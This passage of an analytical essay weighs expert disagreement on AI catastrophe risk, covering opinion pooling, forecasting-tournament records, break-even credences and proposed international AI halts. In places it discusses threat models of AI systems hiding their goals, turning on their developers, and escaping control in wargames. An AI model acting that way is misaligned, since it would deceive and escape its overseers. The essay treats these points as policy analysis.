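Lewis also proposes a test for people who think they know something the experts have missed, which is to show it to the experts. If it is as powerful as they believe, it will change the experts' minds, so they should think less of it if the experts' views hardly change. The adversarial collaboration run by Rosenberg and colleagues was close to such a test, and eight weeks of argument hardly changed either camp's views. By Lewis's standard, both the pessimists and the sceptics should think less of their own arguments.

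Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He agrees that an amateur should not expect to beat the market price of a well-known share, because anyone who spotted an error could make money by correcting it. But many institutions reward no one for correcting an error. His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought far too tight. Its officials did not stand to gain from a better policy, and outsiders could not profit by fixing a bad one, so the bank's expertise was weak evidence that it was right. Yudkowsky only had to recognise that the economists who criticised the bank had the better argument, which did not require him to be a better economist than the bank's staff.

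Expert opinion on AI catastrophe does badly on this test. Nobody, including the pessimists, can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. A company researcher who decides that the work is too dangerous may have to give up a large salary, but the pessimists also have friends, employers and audiences who expect them to be worried. Lewis asks anyone who wants to set the experts aside, "How are you better?" If both camps have these faults, finding them in the experts is a reason to be less confident in every answer, including the pessimists'. Lewis adds that even people with a reputation for being right against the consensus seem to him to be right less than half the time, though more often than chance would predict.

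Few philosophers who study disagreement accept modesty as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and become less modest. Lewis makes an exception for beliefs about modesty itself, which he admits is inelegant. This problem weakens his claim that deference should be almost complete, but not the smaller point that the director's confidence is poor evidence that she is right. Yudkowsky's criticism is most useful for judging how much weight a particular group of experts has earned.

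### Which experts, and how many separate opinions

Lewis acknowledges that it can be hard to say who the experts are. Someone in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible might have asked experts in explosives, who would generally have said no. The right people to ask were the physicists on the Manhattan Project, who would have said yes.

Machine learning researchers have an obvious claim to expertise on how fast AI will progress, a weaker claim on whether a highly capable system would hide its goals, and no special knowledge of whether governments would halt development in time. Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed had not thought extensively about the effects of smarter-than-human AI. Those who have are mainly safety researchers, many of whom chose the work because they were already worried. Lewis describes the same difficulty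 with philosophers of religion, who know the arguments about God best and mostly believe in God, perhaps because believers are more likely to enter the field.

As a partial solution, he suggests using one's own understanding to work out what a question depends on, then deferring to the relevant experts on each part. Astronomers once doubted that space travel was feasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration it would take, but had no expertise in whether a rocket could produce it. Similarly, the director could ask company researchers about the pace of progress, alignment researchers about training, and people who have worked on arms control about the chances of a halt. She would still have to use her own judgment to choose the parts and the people.

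Elga's version of the equal weight view leaves even more room for judgment. He points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected moral questions, and so may never have regarded each other as peers. A pessimist could likewise say that sceptics are wrong about deception, the speed of progress and how institutions behave, and therefore are not peers on AI risk. If sceptics say the same about pessimists, neither side has to change its estimate under the equal weight view. The view gives people a reason to change their estimates only if they first look for some independent sign of competence, such as a record of accurate forecasts.

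The number of opinions can also mislead. Lewis notes that averaging 100 independent guesses makes the typical error ten times smaller. People in the same field are not independent, because they read the same papers and learn from the same teachers. If every opinion has an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n opinions is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

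If 100 opinions had a correlation of 0.5 (both numbers are illustrative), the variance of their average would be 0.505σ², about the same as for two independent opinions. Agreement among a large majority of AI researchers could therefore be much weaker evidence than the size of the majority suggests, and so could agreement among a few dozen safety researchers who learned the argument from the same essays.

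Deference can make the problem worse. In another of Lewis's examples, Charlie joins Adam and Beatrice and privately thinks the chance of an oak is 40%. The average of their three private views is 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam and reports that figure, the average rises to 60%, because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times. Lewis therefore recommends that people keep two numbers. They should normally report their inside view, which others can combine without counting anyone twice, and use their all-things-considered credence for their own decisions.

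### Allowing for a flawed argument

The director can also start from her own argument and ask how likely it is to be wrong. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out a method for this in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about risks such as a disaster at a particle accelerator. When physicists calculate that such a disaster is fantastically unlikely, the chance that they have made a mistake may be much larger than the figure they calculate. For the pessimistic forecast, the formula is

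P(fail) = P(fail | sound) × P(sound) + P(fail | unsound) × P(unsound).

Here "fail" means that the mainline plan fails, and "sound" means that the argument's assumptions and reasoning are good enough to justify its conclusion. The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, as an illustration, that the director gives failure a 90% chance if the argument is sound and 10% if it is not, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is sound. Then

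P(fail) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

The second term matters because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If the pessimists are wrong about how training shapes goals, the plan could still fail for a reason they did not foresee. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of soundness. An estimate of 50% would give the director a credence of 50%, and an estimate of 80% would give a credence of 74%.

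The formula puts pressure on confident optimists as well. With the same illustrative 90%, anyone who wants to keep the chance of failure below 5% has to give the argument less than a 5.6% chance of being sound, even if failure is impossible when it is unsound. Finding one of its steps doubtful is not enough for that. Or take a sceptic whose own argument puts the risk at 0.1%. If he is 95% sure that the argument is sound, and would say 20% if it were not, his figure should be

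0.001 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.011.

That is about 1.1%, eleven times his original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that he is mistaken. These numbers are also invented, but in general, when an estimate is very low, even a small chance that it is wrong can add more to the final probability than the estimate itself.

No formula gives the probability that the argument is sound, and estimating it is the natural point at which to take other people's views into account. If the director chose 20% because a fifth of experts accept the argument, she has already allowed for disagreement. If she then gave her new 26% a weight of one fifth and the sceptics' 10% a weight of four fifths, she would get about 13%, but she would be counting the sceptics twice.

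*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* updates an estimate its author had made a year earlier. The author had multiplied the probabilities of 11 claims to get an inside view of 37.5%, felt this was too high, and reduced it to 3.38% to allow for biases and for factors outside the model. In the formula, a discount that large implies at most a 9% chance that the original argument was sound. The updated all-things-considered figure is 17.42%. The discount initially affected the answer more than any of the 11 claims did, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as they do.

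Discounting also needs a stopping point. A person who lowers their confidence because their reasoning may be flawed can apply the same doubt to the lower figure, and then to the next one, until they believe hardly anything. The blog essay *Epistemic modesty* describes this problem and finds no fully satisfactory solution. In practice, the director can make one estimate of the chance that her reasoning, including the discount, is wrong somewhere, and revise it only when she has a new reason.

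### Two ways to pool opinions

If the director gives all her experts equal weight, the average of their answers is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. The calculation matches the flawed-argument example because the two situations have the same structure. Averaging makes sense when one group has the right model but nobody knows which, so each group's weight is the probability that its model is right.

Another common method uses odds, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. A probability of 90% is odds of 9, and 10% is odds of 1/9. The geometric mean of the odds multiplies them together after raising each to the power of its weight:

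9^0.2 × (1/9)^0.8 = 9^(−0.6) ≈ 0.27.

Odds of 0.27 correspond to a probability of 0.27/1.27, or 21%.

The geometric method has the advantage that the director gets the same probability whether she pools the experts' opinions before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if the plan will fail as if it won't, which triples everyone's odds of failure. The geometric mean then gives about 45% in either order, while ordinary averaging gives 51% if she pools first and 39% if the experts update first. Defenders of averaging can reply that the result is also evidence about which experts are right. The pessimists expected it more than the others did, so their weight should rise, and with the new weights the average is 51% in either order.

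A weakness of the geometric mean is its sensitivity to very low answers. If half of the optimists said 0.1% rather than 10%, the average would drop only from 26% to 22%, but the geometric mean would drop from 21% to 4%. A single answer of zero would make it zero. This sensitivity would be acceptable if people could reliably tell one chance in ten from one in a thousand, but there is reason to doubt that they can. In a public survey connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people who were asked for odds gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who were asked for percentages. The size of the effect surprised staff at the institute that ran the tournament, though one of them expected it to be smaller among experts.

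The choice of average can determine the headline figure. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund contest, Bates argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He put the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thought it more likely than not that the true risk is under 3%. In the online discussion of the entry, he called the geometric mean of odds a sensible default for this case but accepted that there was a reasonable argument for simple means. That argument is strong when someone has to act. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The risk is probably 1%, but a person who doesn't know which figure is right faces a 5.9% chance of catastrophe.

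Neither method corrects for experts copying one another. Suppose the director consulted 100 experts, and 60 of the 80 optimists had adopted the view of the other 20 optimists. If she counts only independent opinions, she has 20 on each side, and both methods give 50%. If instead 15 of the 20 pessimists had copied the other five, the average would be 15% and the geometric mean 13%. These cases differ by far more than the gap between 21% and 26%, so she would do better to find out how the experts formed their views than to worry about which mean to use.

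Both methods also keep the answer within the range of the opinions, which is sometimes a mistake. In an example Lewis takes from Hal Finney, two coins land out of sight and each of two people learns the result of one. Each reports a 50% chance that both coins are heads. Both must then be heads, because anyone who had learned of a tail would have said zero. People with separate evidence can therefore justify a more extreme view together than any of them holds alone. The AI dispute is mostly different, because Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two camps knew each other's arguments and differed in their broader expectations about the world. That is closer to a choice between rival models, which favours the ordinary average.

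### What track records can settle

The director could give more weight to whichever group has forecast better in the past. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to identify that group. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions, explained them and tried to persuade one another, and the organisers paid bonuses to those who did this well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

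The two groups were furthest apart on AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the tournament's AI experts had a median forecast of 3% for extinction from AI, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. These are forecasts of extinction, so they don't directly estimate how likely the mainline plan is to fail.

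*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Participants who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when they cannot soon be proved wrong. This is a fair warning to pessimists, but people with a correct theory about a distant danger could also make extreme forecasts only about the distant future.

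The experts were an unusual group too. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not even represent the experts who signed up.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups did much better than members of the public, but their individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports pooling forecasts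 in general. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

Experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions alone. They had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual results on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI. But rapid progress in language models explains all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones.

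This settles little about extinction, as a rough calculation shows. The experts gave the results about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the groups equally might now give the experts 2.5 times as much weight. That change would raise the average of the two groups' median forecasts of AI-caused extinction from 1.7% to about 2.3%. Even that increase is justified only if skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting catastrophe. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

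Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about a benchmark of hard programming problems, and the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score meant solving five of 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds.

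The panel's experts and superforecasters both gave about a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Some forecasts were lower because the official rules require a two-year wait after publication. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, and in November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Some forecasters had until recently expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035, as the Hindustan Times notes in *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026).

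Superforecasters had moved towards the experts before either problem was solved. In spring 2026 the panel again rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the mean among people who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, which roughly halved the gap in nine months.

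This record is a good reason to give more weight to the pessimists' claim that machine learning will reach transformative AI soon, but it bears much less on whether alignment will fail. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Yudkowsky calling the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. It adds that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming. Faster progress leaves less time to find a way to align AI, so it should somewhat raise the director's credence in the pessimists' forecast. How much depends on how hard she thinks alignment is, and no one's record yet measures that difficulty.

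### The objection to using probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use numbers like these. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory covers technical progress and politics. The third is to rely on personal judgment, but informed people's judgments in the tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more.

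In their view, a good track record doesn't make such a judgment trustworthy, because scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. An evaluator would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and pooling forecasts can't remove a bias that most forecasters share.

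The point about rare risks is convincing when the dispute is between 1% and one in a million. It applies less to the director's problem, where the two camps say 90% and 10%. The difficulty there is the lack of comparable cases, and the best anyone can do is score forecasts of earlier steps, such as whether models learn to deceive their testers.

Defenders of subjective probability reply that it was never meant to be a measured frequency. As the Cosmos Institute explains in *Not Even Wrong*, it expresses how strongly a person believes something on the evidence they have, and the theory requires only that their beliefs be consistent with one another. A probability can therefore be meaningful without a record of similar events, but that doesn't make it trustworthy, because two consistent people can assign the same event probabilities of 1% and 90%.

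A better reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid judging the risk. In the comments at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, then nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. A government that lets development continue is also acting on a view of the danger, even if it calls the danger only "remote" or "speculative".

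Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest where the state would restrict people's freedom. They argue that the state owes those people reasons they could accept, and an official who can cite only a panel's average of 26% has not given any. They exempt companies and other private decision-makers, so the foundation could act on such a figure, while a government would also need evidence it could explain in public.

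Even a private decision-maker should treat 26% as a rough estimate. In the invented example, the director could reasonably arrive at anything from about 13% to 50%, depending on whose opinions she counts as independent. Englander, whose doctoral research is on modelling AI risk, pointed out in a comment at Gary Marcus's newsletter that such a probability matters only in relation to a particular decision. If the threshold for justifying the switch were 5% or 80%, the director's whole range would be on one side of it and she could stop refining the estimate. If the threshold were 30%, her decision would depend on which experts she trusts and how many of them reached their views independently.

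## Calculating how confident one must be to leave the plan

In the invented example, the director's credence that the pessimists are right is between about 13% and 50%. She needs to compare it with the break-even credence, the probability at which staying with the mainline plan and switching have equal expected value. She should work for a halt or a long delay if her credence is above that level, and stay with the plan if it is below. The break-even credence depends on how much better switching would be than staying if the pessimists are right, and how much worse it would be if they are wrong.

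### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the pessimists are right. If they are, the switch raises the chance of a good outcome by B percentage points. If they are wrong, it lowers that chance by C points. The expected gain from switching is

p × B − (1 − p) × C.

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even credence:

p* = C / (B + C).

Suppose the director estimates the chances of a good outcome as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

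| | If the pessimists are right | If the pessimists are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5% | 90% |
| Switch | 25% | 80% |

Here B is 20 and C is 10, so p* is 10/30, or 33%. At a credence of 26%, staying gives a good outcome 67.9% of the time (0.26 × 5 + 0.74 × 90) and switching 65.7%, so she should stay. At 50% she should switch, because switching gives a good outcome 52.5% of the time and staying 47.5%.

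These are chances for the whole world, and one foundation can change them only slightly, but that doesn't affect the threshold. If the foundation's choice moved the world a thousandth of the way from the first row to the second, B and C would both be a thousand times smaller and p* would still be 33%.

The threshold is much more sensitive to what the switch achieves. The next table changes one of the invented numbers at a time.

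| Change to the example | B | C | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Switch gives only 10% if the pessimists are right | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| Switch gives only 70% if they are wrong | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Switch gives 89% if they are wrong | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Switch gives 3.9% if they are right | −1.1 | 10 | None |

The last row uses the result of the foundation's campaign for a halt in the first example. With those numbers, even a director certain that the pessimists were right should stay with the plan, because the switch would not work. In the row above, the switch is effective and has almost no downside, so someone who gave the pessimists only a 10% chance of being right should leave. The decision therefore depends on how well the switch would work and what its downsides are, as well as on P(doom).

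If the director is unsure what the switch would achieve, she should average the possible results before calculating the threshold. Suppose she thinks the switch is equally likely to give a 25% chance or a 3.9% chance in the pessimists' world. The average is about 14.5%, so B is about 9.5 and the break-even credence is 51%. She can't average the two thresholds instead, because one of them doesn't exist.

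She can also use the formula in reverse. If her credence is 26%, the switch is worthwhile only if B is at least 10 × 0.74/0.26, or about 28.5 points, which means a 33.5% chance of a good outcome in the pessimists' world. The first example assumed a 30% chance that a halt would last long enough for someone to solve alignment, so even a guaranteed halt would not be enough. If that chance were 60%, and a failed campaign still left a 1% chance of a good outcome, the campaign would need about a 55% chance of bringing about a halt. These numbers are illustrative, but the case for switching depends heavily on whether governments would agree to a halt and how long they would keep it going.

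### Two designs for a long delay

The most detailed proposal for a halt is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The agreement would last until people could build such systems safely, which might take decades. The coalition has to be worldwide because a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years.

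The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site.

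Limits on computing would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and runs below that size would need no approval. The coalition would therefore also ban research that advances general AI. Inspectors would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies to watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills.

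In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their design for a halt would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that if AI became able to automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Now that AI leads a growing share of that research at Anthropic, a halt would probably need some of these more invasive controls, and the original design may already be too weak.

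In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, which describes a slower but continuing form of AI development called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by preventing rapid AI self-improvement. Developers publish their training methods, and companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability. Development stops for about six months in 2029 while inspectors install monitoring equipment. In the mid-2030s the two governments hold AI at roughly the level of the best human experts and use large numbers of these systems to work on alignment.

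Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how governments would monitor AI chips in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Few companies can design or make advanced chips, so governments can track new ones from the factory, and sales records and electricity use would help them find old ones. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It also calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, which sets a limit on how long the open projects could pause.

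The two designs rest on opposite views about whether AI systems can help to align their successors. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade of work by people alone would probably not solve alignment, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could plausibly do it in a few years. MIRI's researchers doubt this. If they are right, a decade under Plan A could produce much work that nobody can rely on. If Kokotajlo is right, MIRI's ban on research would stop the work most likely to end the halt safely.

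### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the agreement. 80,000 Hours reports that the Plan A team gives its plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

The United States and China began to cooperate on AI in autumn 2026. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on the technology. But Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it was leading by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November they agreed to keep people in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither government explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes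 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. These agreements show that the two leaders can discuss AI, but they require almost nothing of either country compared with a halt, so they are weak evidence that either would accept one.

Trump's argument also exposes a problem with Plan A, which expects China to want a deal because China is behind. The country in front has less reason to offer one. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, doubts that even China would see the need. It puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other technologies. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That may be true, but both countries have to want a deal at the same time, and fear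 of losing the race is unlikely to bring that about because they can't both be far behind.

Fear of their own AI might lead governments to agree to a halt. In the same interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country's own missiles are extremely unlikely to go off by accident, but he thinks it more likely than not that under current conditions its own AI systems would turn on it. A government that believed this would have a reason to stop whatever its rival did. Agreement is therefore most likely in a world where the danger is real and leaders can see it. The director should estimate the chance of a halt separately for the pessimists' world, where accidents might persuade governments, instead of using one figure for every case. She should not raise it too far, because the pessimists also expect dangerous systems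 to hide their goals, and governments would not agree to a halt because of a danger they could not see.

Some people reject both proposals because they don't believe in the danger. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the plan implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Lee's objection is a reason for a low p, but not a reason to think an agreement would fail if the danger were real, so it should not affect the director's estimate of B.

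### Whether an agreement would last

Arms-control treaties are the nearest precedent, and their record is mixed. Alexander notes that the main nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A few decades would be long enough for Plan A, but might not be for a halt that has to last until people solve alignment without much help from AI. Kokotajlo's main objection to a complete shutdown is that it would eventually collapse and development would then resume at full speed. He told 80,000 Hours that he might favour a shutdown if he became convinced that governments could make agreements that would last for decades.

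Tom Davidson describes a stability problem with Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan slows software progress but lets the world keep building chips. Davidson calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, self-improvement would therefore run about 25 times faster than without the deal, and a year of rapid change would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, self-improvement would run about 600 times faster, and the same change would take less than a day.

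Under the plan, each country would put its new data centres where the other could destroy them. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If either broke the agreement, both would lose the computing power they had built since signing it. Davidson doubts that they would go through with this. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return, along with factories and robots that by then would make up most of its economy. China might prefer to race to catch up. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works because each side holds back from attacking, this arrangement works only if each side is willing to attack and accept the consequences.

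*Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a dangerous step in AI research might show up only as a disagreement among experts. The plan has no procedure for settling such disputes, and in one scene of the scenario the two presidents shout at each other until they reach a compromise. The project replies that even this would be better than the present race. That is a fair defence of the plan once it is running, but governments would have to accept it first, and they may be unwilling to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two countries would settle an argument.

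MIRI's design leaves less to destroy but has part of the same problem. Scher and colleagues accept that a country could abandon the agreement and try to build superintelligence quickly, because existing chips would remain. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time needed to a decade or more, but the team chose the milder version to preserve safe uses of AI. The design relies on monitoring and enforcement to give other countries time to react.

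A collapse would do harm mainly if the pessimists are wrong. Davidson points out that if extinction is already 99% likely, speeding up the process by a factor of 100 can't make matters much worse. If the risk is only 10%, a broken agreement could raise it considerably. The danger of collapse therefore belongs mostly in the right-hand column of the director's table, where an illustrative loss of 10 points raised the break-even credence to 50%.

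The AI Futures Project has tried to test such scenarios by having people play the governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group had run about 100 of these exercises. Most began a few months before AI could automate AI research, with no agreement in place. Leaders in those games often decided to shut everything down after a frightening incident, but usually too late. In about ten others, the players started from an informal deal between the United States and China. Those went better on average, but some still failed. In roughly two games, the governments restricted computing so bluntly that researchers made little progress on alignment, and then a new American administration removed the limits and lost control of the AI. In another, alignment succeeded but the US president became a dictator.

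These exercises can reveal ways a plan could fail, but they can't show how often it would, because the organisers wrote the starting conditions and the players knew what the games were about. The better results also depend on assuming that the two governments had already agreed in principle, which looks like the hardest step.

The plan's authors have provided enough figures for a rough calculation. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A happens. Suppose, as an illustration, that the switch was responsible for all of the authors' 5–20% chance of an agreement, and that every agreement which avoided catastrophe led to a good outcome. Keep the invented 1% for a campaign that fails. At the lower end the chance of a good outcome is

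0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.052,

or 5.2%. That is only 0.2 points better than staying, and with C still at 10 the break-even credence is 98%. At the upper end the chance is 17.8%, B is 12.8 and the break-even credence is 44%.

Both assumptions favor switching. Some of that 5–20% would exist whatever any one group did, and a pessimist who trusted AI researchers less than Kokotajlo does would expect more agreements to end in catastrophe. With a credence of 26%, the director should therefore stay. But the result also depends on C, the loss from switching, which the next section examines. If C were 2 points instead of 10, the threshold at the upper end would fall from 44% to 14%, which could reverse her decision.

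### How much extinction risk the benefits could justify

Economists have asked the related question of how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. The best-known model is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). In its simplest form, society uses a powerful AI for T years. Each year of use makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, the chance that people have survived is e^(−δT), and if they have, they are e^(gT) times richer.

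Society should keep using the AI until the risk from another year outweighs the extra growth. That happens when

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is the welfare it brings and u′(c) is the extra welfare from consuming a little more. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year.

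Jones sets g at 10% and δ at 1%, only as examples, so society should stop using the AI when v(c) reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. A coefficient of 1 gives logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. In that case v(c) rises slowly, and society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the total risk should be 2%. If each year of use carried a 2% risk instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all in any of these cases.

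A second version of the model treats the danger as a single gamble. Let U0 be the total welfare of a future without the AI and U1 the total if the AI works. Taking the gamble is worthwhile as long as the risk of extinction is below

δ* = 1 − U0/U1.

The table gives the cutoffs. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate | AI brings infinite consumption at once, same death rate |
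|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With nearly logarithmic utility, a successful AI makes the future about 54% more valuable, which can justify a large gamble. With a coefficient of 2, it makes the future only about 5% more valuable, because people who are already well off gain little from much greater wealth. Even infinite wealth hardly changes this. Longer lives do, because the years of life gained and the years at risk are the same kind of good, and neither loses value as people get richer. Anyone who cites the model to argue for extreme caution should therefore state what they assume about medicine.

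The cutoffs don't determine which plan the director should choose. Jones compares using the AI with a world that safely does without it, and leaves aside how anyone could bring that world about. The director doesn't have that option. At her credence of 26%, staying leaves a 32.1% chance of missing a good outcome. If all of that were extinction, it would be far above the 4.9% and 1.9% cutoffs, and a government that could turn AI off should do so. But in the same illustrative table, switching raises the chance of missing a good outcome to 34.3%.

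MIRI's argument has the same gap. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and note that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. Most people would probably agree, and Jones's model gives the same result with a coefficient of 2 or 3, unless AI greatly extends lives. This implies that the world should be willing to give up a great deal to reduce the risk, but it doesn't show that a campaign for a halt would reduce it.

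Even a risk below the cutoff doesn't show that it's best to use AI now, because the model leaves out the option of using it later. Under Jones's assumptions with a coefficient of 2, an illustrative present risk of 4% passes the test. But waiting five years would be better still if it reduced the risk below about 3.4%. If it halved the risk to 2%, the gain over never using AI would be about two and a half times the gain from using it now. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and that his calculations apply from that point on. Someone can accept his model, think the benefits worth a 4% risk and still favour a delay, provided they expect people to use the time to reduce the risk enough.

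### Deciding with a range of probabilities

The director's range of 13% to 50% includes the illustrative 33% threshold. If she can't justify a single number within the range, she can treat the whole range as her opinion. A strict rule would let her prefer one plan only if it did better at every probability in the range. She could prefer neither plan under that rule, because staying is better at 13% and switching is better at 50%.

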